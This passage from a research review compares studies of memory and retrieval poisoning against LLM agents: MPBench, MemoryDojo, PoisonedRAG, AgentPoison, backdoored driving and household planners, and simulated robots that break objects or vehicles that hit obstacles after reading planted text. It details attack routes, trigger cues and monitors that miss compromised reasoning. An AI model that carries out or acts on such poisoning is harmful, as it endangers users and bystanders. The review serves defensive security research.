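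- **Compaction:** when the context fills up or the session ends, the agent summarises what happened and saves the summary.
- **Experience to procedure:** after finishing a task, the agent writes down the steps as a reusable skill.

They then list nine weaknesses that make these channels open to attack.

| Where | Weakness | Channels affected |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Cannot reliably separate instructions from data | Direct instruction |
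| Model | Cannot reliably tell which source a statement came from | Standing rule, compaction |
| Prompt | Vague criteria for what to save | Standing rule |
| Prompt | No distinction between trusted and untrusted sources in summaries | Compaction |
| System | No check between the decision to save and the store | Direct instruction, standing rule, compaction |
| System | One context shared by all sources | Direct instruction, standing rule, compaction |
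| System | Outside text can fill the context and so trigger a summary | Compaction |
| System | No inspection of new skills | Experience to procedure |
| System | Each error-free run of a poisoned skill counts as validation, so later revisions build on it | Experience to procedure |

The MPBench benchmark measures this effect with 3,240 test cases in six classes of attack. The experiments ran it on two agent programs, OpenClaw and HERMES, both using the model GPT-OSS-120B. After each task, a separate model checked whether the memory contained the attacker's statement. The agent then received a related request in a new session, and the checking model judged whether the agent's reply reflected that statement.

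HERMES saved the attacker's statement in 66.7% of cases and OpenClaw in 34.3%. Once saved, the statement influenced the later session in 64.7% of cases on HERMES and 17.4% on OpenClaw. Multiplying the two rates within each class of attack and averaging the products gives roughly 43% for HERMES and 5% for OpenClaw. Both used the same model, so the difference comes from the programs around it.

Dash and colleagues point to two design choices in HERMES. It has a looser rule about what to keep and a small memory limit, so it writes and summarises often. It also copies its memory into the context at the start of every session. OpenClaw reads its memory only when the agent decides to search it, so a false entry can stay there unread. Both of HERMES's design choices help an agent with long tasks, so they are hard to give up.

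One of the six classes consists of a false fact that looks like ordinary knowledge and contains no instruction to save it. OpenClaw saved the fact in 8.3% of cases, and in 5.9% of those it affected a later session. HERMES saved it in 64.5% of cases, and in 42.1% of those it affected a later session. The best of four prompt-injection detectors caught 84% of attacks with explicit signs, such as an order to remember something, but only 42.5% of attacks without them. False facts about a building or a machine would probably lack such signs and be harder to detect.

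The benchmark used only one model, and another might save more or less. For email, chat and web tasks, the team also pasted the hostile text into the prompt under a label that told the agent not to trust it. An agent that fetched the text itself might not see such a warning, so the rates for those tasks may be too low.

### The same text in five memory systems

MPBench compares two complete agents, while *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) keeps the agent and the tasks the same and changes the memory system. It also follows the agent for much longer. Each run is a sequence of three to 60 tasks from office work, travel booking, banking and workplace chat, and each task starts in a fresh session. The attacker's text appears once, in the result of a single tool call, so it can affect later tasks only through memory.

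The middle columns of the table show results from 93 runs with the model GPT-5.6-Luna, each limited to one kind of work. The last column shows results from runs that mixed all four kinds and began with about 50 ordinary conversations in memory.

| Memory system | What it stores | Text saved | Retrieved in later sessions | Attacker's aim met in later tasks | Runs affected at least once | Later tasks affected, memory already full of ordinary conversations |
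|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | Linked notes | 98.9% | 89.8% | 21.0% | 45.7% | 4.7% |
| Graphiti | A graph of entities and relations | 98.4% | 33.4% | 7.8% | 24.7% | 1.5% |
| Letta | Layers, with a core that stays in context | 98.9% | 64.9% | 15.3% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Mem0 | Facts extracted from each session | 60.8% | 56.7% | 7.9% | 14.5% | 2.6% |
| Memora | Facts linked to the episodes they came from | 97.9% | 86.2% | 20.4% | 38.7% | 5.3% |

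Four of the systems saved the attacker's text, or a recognisable part of it, nearly every time. They differed mainly in what they returned afterwards. In one banking run, Graphiti stored the text word for word, but its search returns short statements of how things are related, and those statements omitted the text. Mem0 lost the text earlier, probably because its model dropped it when condensing the session into facts.

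Even after retrieving the attacker's text, the agent did what the attacker wanted only about a quarter of the time in four of the systems, and less often with Mem0. When Yang and colleagues adapted the text to each memory system, the share of later tasks affected rose in every system, from 7.8% to 9.3% with Graphiti and from 15.3% to 46.3% with Letta. Letta's retrieval rate rose by only seven percentage points, so most of its increase came from the agent following the text more often after retrieving it.

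The false text also spread into records that the memory systems wrote or rewrote in later sessions. In about 40% of the sessions where A-MEM retrieved poisoned records, it retrieved at least one of these later ones.

The last column supports the re-test of MINJA. Its runs had both more varied tasks and a fuller memory, but when Yang and colleagues kept the varied tasks and removed the earlier conversations, every system showed a larger effect. The fuller memory reduced the effect because the search had more entries it could return; four systems still saved the text in over 95% of runs. Letta changed the most, retrieving the text in 55.7% of later sessions without the earlier conversations and in 7.9% with them.

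A low success rate per task can still add up over a run. With Memora, the attacker succeeded in only 5.3% of later tasks when the memory was full, but at least once in 45.2% of runs. The second figure is the one that matters for actions that cannot be undone, such as bank transfers.

### Records of tasks that never happened

An agent that learns from experience can pick up a bad habit from a false record of success. Srivastava and He tested this with *MemoryGraft* on a data-analysis agent that uses GPT-4o. A documentation file leads the agent to build a store of 110 records of past tasks. Ten of the records recommend an unsafe shortcut, such as skipping validation, and are labelled as safe.

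Over 12 ordinary queries, the search returned 48 records, and 23 of them (47.9%) were among the ten poisoned ones, which made up only 9% of the store. But the attacker's file also supplied the ordinary records, so the poisoned ones did not have to compete with any that the agent had saved by itself. The paper says that the agent then adopts the shortcuts, but it measures only retrieval.

### Why the rates do not form a ranking

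The table sets the six studies side by side by stage. Its ranges cover the models, agents or memory systems in each study.

| Study | Write | Retrieval | Later reasoning or action | What the last rate is a share of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues | 98.2% | Not reported separately | 76.8% | All test queries about the victim's term |
| Sunil and colleagues, six correct records in memory | 27% and nearly 100% | Not reported separately | 0–7% | All attack variants |
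| Pulipaka and colleagues, action memories | 6.5–97.0% | 94–98% | 60–89% | Related tasks with the memory already in context |
| Dash and colleagues | 34.3% and 66.7% | Not reported separately | 17.4% and 64.7% | Cases in which the agent had saved the statement |
| Yang and colleagues, unadapted text | 60.8–98.9% | 33.4–89.8% | 7.8–21.0% | All later tasks in the run |
| Srivastava and He | Not reported as a rate | 47.9% of returned records | Not measured | – |

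The names of the measures are also confusing. Dash and colleagues call their write rate the "attack success rate" and a change in the agent's later behaviour "retrieval success". Dong and colleagues use "attack success rate" for the effect on later answers. *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (2026) avoids this problem by counting an attack as successful only if it changes what the agent visibly does. It uses writing and retrieval only to diagnose where an attack stops.

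The choice of denominator can reverse a ranking even within one study. In the whole-chain test of *Hidden in Memory*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved three of the 100 action memories for related tasks and then acted on all three. It had the highest rate of use after retrieval of the five models (100%) but the lowest rate over the whole chain (3%). In *MemoryDojo*, Letta did worse than Graphiti by the share of later tasks affected, but better by the share of runs affected at least once.

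The experimental conditions also differ. An attacker who sends 15 queries has more chances to succeed than one who plants a single passage. MINJA's later queries all concern the patient or product under attack, while *MemoryDojo* uses whatever tasks come next. *MemoryDojo* counts a write as successful if the agent saves a fragment of the attacker's text, whereas *Hidden in Memory* requires a memory with the attacker's intended meaning. Even if everything else matched, GPT-4 with a nearly empty memory and GPT-5.6-Luna with a crowded one would give different results.

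Comparisons within a study are safer than comparisons between studies, and some of their results agree. Correct or unrelated records already in memory weakened the attack in three studies, although hardly at all for MINJA's shopping agent. Programs that load memory automatically or search it broadly gave a false entry more chances to be read. A high write rate predicted little about later behaviour.

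### How near the tasks come to physical devices

Dong and colleagues introduce their attack with a driving agent whose poisoned memory makes it stop suddenly on a freeway, but they did not test any vehicles. *Hidden in Memory* comes closer to testing a physical system, with a simulated smart-home assistant among its agents. Across the six models, that assistant performed or attempted the attacker's action in 32 of 54 trials (59%). However, all the attacker's goals in this part of the test involved leaking data, so the result does not show whether a false memory could make the assistant unlock a door or turn on a heater.

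The same study includes an assistant for manufacturing specifications. The attacker tried to make it commit sabotage, such as changing a critical number or removing a warning, and the assistant did so or attempted to in 25 of 60 trials (42%). A wrong number in a specification could eventually reach a machine, but these trials took place in a simulated workspace with no machine attached.

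## Experiments with poisoned retrieval stores, including driving planners

In most studies of poisoned retrieval stores, the researchers put hostile records directly into the store, rather than having the agent save them, and measure what happens when the agent searches it. The reported success rates therefore assume that the false text has already been stored. Several of the studies tested LLM planners for cars, so they come closer to testing physical motion than the memory experiments, which used hospital and office tasks.

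### Two conditions for a planted text

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) tested attacks on question-answering systems that did not control any machine. The attacker picks a question and a false answer, then adds a few texts to the store to make the system give that answer. The attacker cannot read the rest of the store or query the language model. In the black-box version, the attacker also knows nothing about the search program.

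A planted text has to meet two conditions. The retrieval condition is that the search returns the text for the chosen question. The generation condition is that the model gives the false answer when the text is its only context. For a question $q$, a false answer $r$, a store $D$ and a set of planted texts $\Gamma$, a planted text $p$ must satisfy

$$p \in \mathrm{Top}_k(q;\, D \cup \Gamma) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mathrm{LLM}(q, \{p\}) = r$$

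The first condition corresponds to the retrieval stage, and the second is close to uptake in reasoning. In practice, a poisoned text can meet both conditions and still fail, because it shares the context with other texts, some of which may be correct.

The tests used three public collections of questions, each with its own store: Natural Questions (2,681,468 texts), HotpotQA (5,233,329) and MS-MARCO (8,841,823). Zou and colleagues targeted 100 questions in each collection and planted five texts per question. The system retrieved the five texts that best matched each question. Across eight language models, including GPT-4 and PaLM 2, the black-box attack produced the false answer for 88 to 99% of the questions. Without an attack, the system with PaLM 2 answered 70 to 83% correctly.

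Five planted texts among millions can fill the model's context because the system retrieves only five texts per question. On Natural Questions, planted texts made up 96% of those retrieved. When the system retrieved more than five texts, clean ones were included and the attack succeeded less often. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes PoisonedRAG as effective only when the planted texts outnumber the retrieved texts that contain the correct answer. The attack's success therefore depends more on the number of competing texts on the same subject than on the size of the store.

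The comparison attacks show what happens when a text meets only one condition. The table gives results with PaLM 2.

| Planted texts | Share of retrieved places, Natural Questions | False answers, Natural Questions | Share of retrieved places, HotpotQA | False answers, HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meet only the retrieval condition | 100% | 3% | 100% | 6% |
| Fail the retrieval condition | 0% | 2% | 0% | 1% |
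| Ordinary false passages | 48% | 69% | 99% | 100% |
| Instructions to give the false answer | 73% | 62% | 99% | 93% |
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | 96% | 97% | 100% | 99% |

The ordinary false passages most resemble the note about the empty study. They contain no instruction, and nobody adjusted them to rank highly, but they produced the false answer for 69% of the questions in one collection and all the questions in the other. On HotpotQA, the search returned false passages and instructions almost equally often, and the model followed the false passages slightly more often.

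These rates count an answer as false if it contains the attacker's wording anywhere. Dahal and Xiong objected in *Prevented is Not Protected* (2026) that a model can mention a false answer without endorsing it, and found that the choice of criterion can change which defence looks best. The problem seems modest for PoisonedRAG. When Zou and colleagues checked the Natural Questions answers by hand, their rates for the black-box attack were within about five percentage points of the automatic ones.

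### A driving planner with 23,000 stored experiences

In *AgentPoison*, Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024) tested retrieval poisoning on agents, including Agent-Driver, an LLM planner for autonomous driving. Agent-Driver stores about 23,000 past driving experiences. For a new scene, it retrieves the most similar ones, uses a language model to choose the most relevant, and then plans an action and a path.

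The team added 20 poisoned experiences, about 0.09% of the store. The attack is a backdoor, designed so that the planner retrieves the poisoned records only when the query contains a marker chosen by the attacker and drives normally otherwise. The attacker must therefore be able to add text to both the query and the store. The attacker also needs access to the program that computes the embeddings, although the markers often worked on other embedding programs too.

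Chen and colleagues measured three rates on 250 driving scenes. Retrieval succeeded only if every retrieved record was poisoned, because otherwise Agent-Driver might choose a clean one. The second rate is the share of those cases in which the planner chose the intended action, a sudden stop. The third is the end effect, which compares the planned path $\hat\zeta$ with the path $\zeta$ in the driving data over the next $T = 3$ seconds. An attack counted as successful if the average squared distance between them exceeded a preset threshold $\tau$:

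$$\frac{1}{T}\int_{t}^{t+T} \lVert \hat\zeta(s) - \zeta(s) \rVert^2 \, ds > \tau$$

The team used two language models, GPT-3.5 and a fine-tuned Llama 3 with eight billion parameters. They paired each with two retrievers, one trained by contrasting matching and non-matching pairs and the other trained end to end with a language model. The fourth column below is the product of the second and third.

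| Model and retriever | Retrieval | Sudden stop, once retrieved | Product | Path deviation | Normal accuracy with poisoned store (clean store) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, contrastive | 80.0% | 68.5% | 54.8% | 56.8% | 91.1% (91.6%) |
| GPT-3.5, end-to-end | 84.4% | 64.9% | 54.8% | 59.6% | 92.0% (92.7%) |
| Llama 3, contrastive | 78.0% | 94.7% | 73.9% | 54.7% | 84.0% (83.6%) |
| Llama 3, end-to-end | 82.4% | 93.2% | 76.8% | 58.9% | 82.4% (83.0%) |

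Normal accuracy hardly changed, so ordinary test drives would not have revealed the poisoned records.

The path deviation is harder to interpret. Chen and colleagues describe it as the final impact on the environment and give a collision as an example, but a path can differ from the recorded one without causing a collision. The test is also a replay, so no simulated car follows the planned path and no other road user reacts to it.

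Much weaker attacks also had high deviation rates. The weakest comparison attack on GPT-3.5 with the contrastive retriever filled the retrieved set with poisoned entries in only 18.5% of scenes, and the planner stopped suddenly in 76.1% of those, or about 14% of all scenes. But 37.8% of the planner's paths counted as deviations. Across all four set-ups, the comparison attacks had deviation rates between 37% and 54%. Some of these deviations may come from scenes where only part of the retrieved set was poisoned, and others may be ordinary planning errors. The results omit the planner's deviation rate without an attack, so it is unclear how much of AgentPoison's 55 to 60% the poison caused. The retrieval and sudden-stop rates are more reliable evidence.

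Later writers often quote the paper's abstract instead, which gives an average attack success rate above 80% with under 0.1% of the store poisoned. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) repeats this figure. It matches the average for retrieval, which was 81.2% across the study's three agents, including a question-answering agent and a hospital-records agent. The averages were lower for the intended action (59.4%) and the end effect (62.6%). The poisoned share was also above 0.1% for the hospital agent, with two records added to about 700.

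### A knowledge attack that needs a poisoned model

Jiao, Xie and colleagues compared three kinds of backdoor in driving and household planning in *Can We Trust Embodied Agents?* (2024; published at ICLR 2025), a study also known as BALD. They tested driving in the HighwayEnv simulator and on nuScenes, a set of recorded street scenes, and household planning in VirtualHome, a simulated home. The attacks were meant to make the car change lanes wrongly or drive into an obstacle, and to make the household agent leave a knife on a bed.

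In all three attacks, the attacker fine-tunes a language model to misbehave in response to a cue and publishes it for others to download. The cue is in the query in the word attack, in the robot's surroundings in the scenario attack, and in a record that the agent retrieves in the knowledge attack. The last row of the table shows a comparison attack that put poisoned worked examples in the prompt of a model with clean fine-tuning. Ranges cover GPT-3.5, LLaMA-2 and PaLM 2, but the household results are for GPT-3.5 only.

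| Attack | Poisoned weights | HighwayEnv | nuScenes | Household |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word | Yes | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Scenario | Yes | 74–100% | 36–86% | 85% |
| Knowledge | Yes | 95–100% | 35.5% | 100% |
| Poisoned examples in the prompt | No | 6–48% | 10–26% | 20% |

On nuScenes, the knowledge attack succeeded every time the agent retrieved the poisoned record, so its success rate depended only on retrieval and was the same for all three models. The poisoned records there described a fairly common scene, so the agent could retrieve many similar records instead. The store held fewer such alternatives on HighwayEnv, where the poisoned records described a rare scene.

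The attack depends on the model's weights, although its name suggests retrieval-store poisoning. Jiao and colleagues kept the stored records factually and logically accurate apart from the added cue. In the retrieval set-ups, the cue alone changed the accuracy of models with clean fine-tuning by at most four percentage points. Replacing the model would therefore make the record nearly harmless, but the original model would still misbehave on the cue even if the record were deleted.

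Liu and colleagues therefore list the study under models, training data and components rather than memory and retrieval. In this report's terms, it is mainly training-data poisoning with retrieval as the delivery route. The near-100% rates do not measure the risk from a poisoned store searched by a clean model. The bottom row is a better guide to that risk, although its examples were put directly into the prompt rather than retrieved by a search.

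Poisoned weights also weaken the protection that clean records can provide. In the re-test of MINJA, correct records about the same patient nearly stopped the attack. In Jiao and colleagues' test, the poisoned PaLM 2 mostly behaved normally once two clean examples accompanied the marked one, but the poisoned GPT-3.5 still misbehaved almost every time, even with ten clean examples.

The household test came closest to carrying out the planner's instructions. In one demonstration of the scenario attack, a user asked the simulated agent to wash the dishes, and it put a knife on the bed. Even without an attack, GPT-3.5 fine-tuned on clean data completed only 40% of its household tasks.

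### What changes with realistic search

Researchers have since repeated the older attacks on systems with components normally used in practice. Many systems use a reranker, a second model that reads the query together with each retrieved candidate and ranks the candidates by relevance. In *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*, Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested rerankers in a system running Llama-3-8B, using 500 questions from the Natural Questions dataset. They trained the rerankers only on harmless documents and normalised the candidates before ranking them. The success rate of black-box PoisonedRAG fell from 72.6% to 34.8% with one reranker and 31.6% with another, while that of planted instructions fell from 67.2% to less than 5%.

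The figure for ordinary false passages fell much less, from 37.0% to 27.6% and 30.2%. These passages read like normal documents, so the reranker was less likely to put them last. A robot with a reranker might therefore block most planted commands but still retrieve most of the false facts. The same paper presents a new attack that gets past rerankers.

Splitting documents also weakens the attacks. Retrieval systems usually store long documents as separate chunks, which can cut a planted statement off from the words that would get it retrieved. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found in *Confundo* that earlier attacks lost much of their effect when documents were split, and that slightly rewording the question could halve their success. Their own attack withstood both changes better, so the older attacks' lower success rates are not an upper limit on the risk.

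In *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran 13 attacks against seven defences. The attacks worked well on five standard question sets but significantly less well on ten expanded versions of them. Agents that use retrieval remained susceptible.

Choosing among the retrieved records can also help. *Accept Changes, Reject Attacks* (2026) tested small language models as memory managers, which decide which records the agent reads. Even without special training, these managers let through at most 6% of the AgentPoison cases. An agent that read every record let through all the AgentPoison and PoisonedRAG cases. But a manager that has to pick the best match can't help if every candidate is poisoned, which happened in about 80% of scenes in the Agent-Driver test.

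### Newer models and driving

In *BackdoorAgent*, Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) re-tested PoisonedRAG and AgentPoison on newer models, with driving as one of four tasks. In the driving task, the attacker tried to cause an unsafe control action such as a sudden stop.

| Model | Normal driving accuracy | PoisonedRAG success | AgentPoison success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 51.5% | 37.8% | 39.0% |
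| Gemini 3 Flash | 63.8% | 80.0% | 48.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 39.5% | 77.2% | 92.7% |
| GPT-5 mini | 57.5% | 75.6% | 95.2% |
| Qwen3-Max | 44.5% | 72.4% | 82.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 40.5% | 77.5% | 39.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 48.4% | 22.5% | 78.1% |
| Kimi K2 | 54.0% | 54.5% | 57.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 45.3% | 14.9% | 80.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 50.4% | 22.2% | 31.5% |

Newer models have not eliminated either attack. GPT-5 mini followed AgentPoison slightly more often than the older GPT-4o mini, although it drove better without an attack. Models that resisted one attack also did not reliably resist the other. On Qwen2.5-72B, PoisonedRAG succeeded in 14.9% of trials and AgentPoison in 80.5%. Success rates also depended on the task. On web shopping, AgentPoison never succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.5 but succeeded in 86.7% of trials against Gemini 3 Flash.

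These rates are not accident rates. Feng and colleagues also checked the attacked runs for driving success and safety constraints, using the same check as for normal driving. With GPT-5 mini under AgentPoison, 95.2% of runs showed the attacker's behaviour and 48.0% passed the check. These figures add up to 143.2%, so at least 43.2% of runs did both. Either many of the induced actions were harmless where they occurred or the check missed the harm.

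The team describes driving as a closed loop, in which each action changes the next situation, but gives few details of the vehicle or its surroundings. Its software simulates an attack by replacing one component of the agent, such as swapping the memory for one that returns poisoned content. The rates may therefore reflect how readily a model follows a poisoned record more than how often a search would find one.

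A smaller experiment used a false premise without any marker. *Security Risks of Agentic Vehicles* (2025) describes a car with several cooperating agents, tested with Llama 3.1. A personal agent stores the driver's preferences, a strategy agent turns them into a target speed, and a safety check reviews the result. The researchers added one memory entry with a false claim that a minor fault limited the car's speed to about 45 km/h. Across eight driving situations, target speeds fell from 80–90 km/h to 30–60 km/h. The safety check approved every target speed because it tested only for speeds beyond physical limits.

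As with the note about the empty study, the agents drew a sensible conclusion from a false statement. They chose low target speeds, which are often safe but can be dangerous in fast traffic, though the model sometimes chose speeds well above the false limit. Eight situations are too few to estimate a success rate, and the experiment did not test the target speeds in simulated or real driving.

### Who can write to the store

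All these attacks require someone to get a record into the store. Chen and colleagues assume the attacker has partial access to the agent's database. Jiao and colleagues assume limited access, and also that the victim has downloaded the attacker's model. A sceptic could object that few outsiders have such access, and that someone who could edit a car's internal records might find more direct ways to harm it. If so, high success rates would be a poor guide to how often attacks will happen.

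Many retrieval stores take in material from people their owners do not know, so an attacker may be able to add poisoned text. Zou and colleagues mention edits to Wikipedia, false news, hostile websites and insiders who can add to a company's documents. They cite an estimate, which its authors considered conservative, that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia documents. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) calls this passive poisoning, which resembles the passive injection that Greshake and colleagues described. Hu and colleagues tested their attack on the assumption that the attacker could prepare a document for the system to collect but had no access to the system itself.

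*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* argues that designers have prepared for the wrong attacker by expecting hostile questions from users, when the danger can come from hostile documents that an agent retrieves without any user's involvement. On this view, attackers don't need to break in to get write access, because automatic collection ordinarily provides it.

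The answer is strong for an assistant that reads the web but weaker for Agent-Driver, whose store holds driving experiences rather than encyclopedia articles. Chen and colleagues suggest that a third-party service might host an agent's memory, which would give access to the service's staff or anyone who broke into it. Fewer people would have that access than can edit a public page. The false speed limit likewise required access to one driver's personal memory.

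Robots that consult public sources are more exposed. *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* (2026) cites MineDojo, which uses online tutorials, videos and wiki pages to guide agents in a virtual world. A poisoned entry in a robot's store could misstate where an object is, what a tool can do, what the user prefers or which safety rule applies. The survey presents these as possibilities and reports no case of a robot acting on a poisoned entry.

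The highest success rates may apply less to stores that are easier to write to. A public page goes through the collection process, which may split it into chunks, and then competes with other pages on the same subject. The attacker also has to guess how users will word their questions. Placing finished records directly in the store, as Chen and colleagues did, avoids most of these obstacles but requires access that fewer people have. A realistic test would have to measure the success rate through the same route it assumes the attacker can use.

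Attackers can also poison memory through agents that write their own memories, but the rates for directly placed records do not apply to these agents either. *MemPoison* (2026) criticises earlier work for treating an agent's memory as a passive store, when many memory systems condense or discard text before saving it, as Mem0 appeared to do in *MemoryDojo*.

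## Trials with robots and simulated robot teams

As of early December 2026, the research literature seems to contain no complete test of memory poisoning in a robot. Such a test would need two sessions. In the first, the agent would save a false statement. In the second, with the original source gone, it would retrieve the statement, plan from it and move the robot, and the experimenters would record any unsafe motion. Liu and colleagues list no such trial in their survey of attacks. Li and colleagues predict that poisoned robot memory would lead to repeated unsafe behaviour, but the demonstration they describe is on a software assistant. Yang and colleagues leave tests of *MemoryDojo* in broader deployment settings to future work.

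The two closest trials each cover part of the path from poisoned memory to physical action. In *When Prompts Control Robots*, Nagaraja and colleagues tracked a false claim through the shared memory of simulated robots, but only within a single run. In an older study, planted examples in a model's context made real vehicles crash, but the model had no persistent memory.

Memory poisoning could be tested on PHILIA, a robot system described in *A Glimpse into Long-term Physical Coexistence with Intelligent Robots* (2026). PHILIA keeps facts about the user, preferences and standing instructions in text files between sessions. Its memory system comes from OpenClaw, one of the two agent programs that Dash and colleagues attacked. PHILIA's agent treats a retrieved memory as background information, asks the robot for the current scene, and sends a structured request through a gateway. Software on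 the robot makes the real-time safety checks. Checking the scene would help little against a false note about what the user wants or allows, because a camera can't show that.

### A simulated kitchen with shared memory

Nagaraja and colleagues tested LLaMAR, a planning program that controls several robots at once, in the household simulator AI2-THOR. All 252 runs took place in the same kitchen, with GPT-4o-mini as the language model and a limit of 30 steps. At each step, a planner divides the job into subtasks, an actor chooses each robot's next action, and a verifier checks which subtasks are complete. All three are calls to the language model and receive the same task description, subtask list and shared memory. A separate program without a language model scored the runs from the simulator's records, so planted text could not distort the scores.

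In the main task, the robots had to put bread, lettuce and a tomato in the fridge. The attacker wanted them to break a mug and an egg or, in a harder version, to shut a knife in the microwave. The hostile text appeared either in the task instruction or in one robot's observations. LLaMAR cannot read signs, so the researchers inserted the text directly into the observations and regard the resulting success rates as an upper bound.

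The study's attack success rate is the average share of the attacker's listed actions that the robots completed. With one robot, a plain order to break the two objects achieved 35%, and text disguised as a system override achieved 50%. A notice that falsely described the objects as contaminated, and ordered the robot to break them, achieved 65%. The robot always returned to its original job after following the false notice, but rarely did so after the override.

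When the text arrived through the robot's observations, the average success rate over three kinds of text was 63% for breaking the two objects and 15% for the harder goal, the four steps with the knife.

The simulator blocked almost nothing the model attempted, with an average gap of only two percentage points between attempted and completed actions. Robots in a real kitchen would probably complete fewer actions, because grasps fail and objects slip. AI2-THOR also let the robots slice an egg they had already broken. It does not simulate fire or injury, so any danger has to be inferred from the actions, such as shutting a knife in a microwave.

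With two robots, called Alice and Bob, the false notice could affect a robot whose own observations did not include it. By default, LLaMAR chooses both robots' actions in a single call that contains both sets of observations. When the notice was only in Alice's observations, Bob took harmful actions in all five runs, while Alice mostly carried on with the food. When it was only in Bob's observations, Alice did nothing harmful. The researchers attribute this difference to Alice's observations coming first in the prompt and Alice's action coming first in the reply.

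In 13 of 30 attacked runs, the robots in these teams put all the food away and also achieved the attacker's goal, so a monitor that checked only whether the food was in the fridge would have failed to detect the attack.

### From memory to reasoning to action

Nagaraja and colleagues then gave each robot its own actor call, which removed Alice's observations from Bob's prompt. With the same notice in Alice's observations, Bob did nothing harmful in five runs, compared with three runs out of five under the shared call. The robots still shared a task description, subtask list and memory, so text could reach Bob indirectly.

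The team tried eleven new texts, each in one run. Seven targeted the subtask list and changed the planner's output, but Bob followed the task description instead. The other four targeted the shared memory, where hostile content remained for up to 29 steps. None of the eleven texts made Bob carry out a harmful action, although in one run Bob stood idle for a time and refused to handle the food.

The earlier texts had given Bob a goal that conflicted with its task. A twelfth text claimed that an egg was contaminating the food and told Bob to break it. Like the note about the empty study, this text contained a false premise that fitted the user's request, but it also included an instruction.

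In the first run with this text, the actor call for Alice wrote the claim into shared memory at step 1. By step 10, Bob's stated reasons for putting food in the fridge included protecting it from contamination. By step 22, Bob gave this reason for every action. At step 25, with the food in the fridge, Bob broke the egg.

The team repeated this variant five times and describes the results as three layers.

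| Layer | Evidence | Runs | Share of runs that reached the layer before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | The false claim is in the shared memory that Bob's call reads | 5 of 5 | – |
| Reasoning | Bob's stated reasons refer to the contamination | 4 of 5 | 80% |
| Action | Bob carries out a harmful action | 1 of 5 | 25% |

The chance of a harmful action is the product of the three rates:

$$\frac{5}{5} \times \frac{4}{5} \times \frac{1}{4} = \frac{1}{5}$$

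The memory layer combines writing and retrieval, because LLaMAR puts the shared memory into every prompt without a search. The action layer combines planning and execution. The model therefore covers all five stages in a sense, but only within one run. It doesn't test whether the claim would persist into another session or whether a search would retrieve it there.

Most of the loss came between reasoning and action. While food remained on the counter, the false claim and the task description both led Bob to put it in the fridge. They implied different actions only once the job was finished. In the run with the harmful action, the robots finished the job at step 13 and Bob broke the egg at step 26. In two other runs they finished at step 10, but Bob spent the remaining steps visiting drawers and opening cabinets. The researchers suggest ending a run as soon as the job is complete. However,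 a household robot with persistent memory would eventually receive another job, and the false claim might then lead it to act differently from how the user wanted.

### What five runs can establish

One harmful run in five gives only a rough estimate of the rate, with a standard 95% confidence interval from under 1% to about 72%. The ordinary false notice produced no harmful action by Bob in five runs, and a difference of one run could easily be chance. The difference in reasoning, four runs against none, is less likely to be chance. But the team chose to repeat this variant because it had already worked once, after eleven others had failed, which weakens that evidence too.

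Other results from the study show how much outcomes can vary with only five runs. Under the shared call, the notice in Alice's observations led Bob to harmful actions in all five runs of one phase, but in only three of five when the researchers repeated the condition. Three robots completed the fridge task in two of five runs without an attack, and in four of five when the last robot's observations contained hostile text. The researchers attribute the higher completion rate to the other two robots working harder to compensate, which may be right, but chance could also explain it.

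The team describes its figures as point estimates and warns against applying them to other models, homes or robots. There is stronger evidence that the path exists than for any of its rates. One robot's call wrote a false claim into shared memory, and that claim appeared in another robot's stated reasoning and, at least once, affected its action.

### Monitoring behaviour and monitoring reasoning

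For most of these runs, Bob took correct actions, such as putting food in a fridge, but justified them by the false contamination. This was visible only in the model's written reasoning, in some cases for up to 20 steps before any harmful action. Nagaraja and colleagues conclude that watching behaviour alone would miss the compromise, and they propose checking whether a robot's reasons mention threats that are absent from its own observations.

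This proposal could catch a false premise before it has an effect, but the researchers did not test it. Shared memory lets one robot act on what another has seen, so a robot that had learned of a real spill from a teammate would trigger the same alarm. A monitor would therefore also need a record of where each claim came from. In addition, a model may act on a saved statement without mentioning it in its written reasoning.

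An investigator who looks only at the robots' actions can also blame the wrong robot. In the shared-call runs, Bob did most of the damage, although the hostile text was in Alice's observations. The researchers therefore recommend tracing each harmful action back to the input that led to it.

### Planted examples that made vehicles crash

*Compromising Embodied Agents with Contextual Backdoor Attacks* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) reports the clearest case of planted context causing real hardware to move, though it used GPT-3.5, a model long since superseded. The paper tested robots whose programs are written by a language model. The model learns the format from examples in its context, each pairing an instruction with a suitable program. The attacker poisons some of these examples without changing the model's weights.

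The attack then needs two cues. A word in the user's instruction leads the model to include a call to a function the attacker supplied. The function behaves normally until the robot's camera detects a particular object. In simulation, the attack succeeded in 82.5% of cases with a household agent and 83.3% with a robot arm.

The team next used the Jetbot, a small wheeled robot, for lane keeping, avoiding a vehicle ahead and parking. They ran each task 20 times with the object in view and 20 times without it.

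| Task | Attack success, object in view | Failure, object absent |
|---|---|---|
| Lane keeping | 100% | 20% |
| Avoiding the vehicle ahead | 90% | 25% |
| Parking | 95% | 25% |

The last column matters because the Jetbot often failed even without the second cue. Subtracting those failures leaves an increase of 65 to 80 percentage points.

The final trial used a full-size commercial vehicle chassis in a closed test area. The user asked it to drive forward and stop behind a cardboard box. In the ten attacked runs, with the object in view, the vehicle hit the box eight times. In the other two, the camera failed to recognise the object. Without the object, the vehicle stopped in time in all ten runs. In three of the eight collisions, it began to warn and brake in the last half-second, too late to stop.

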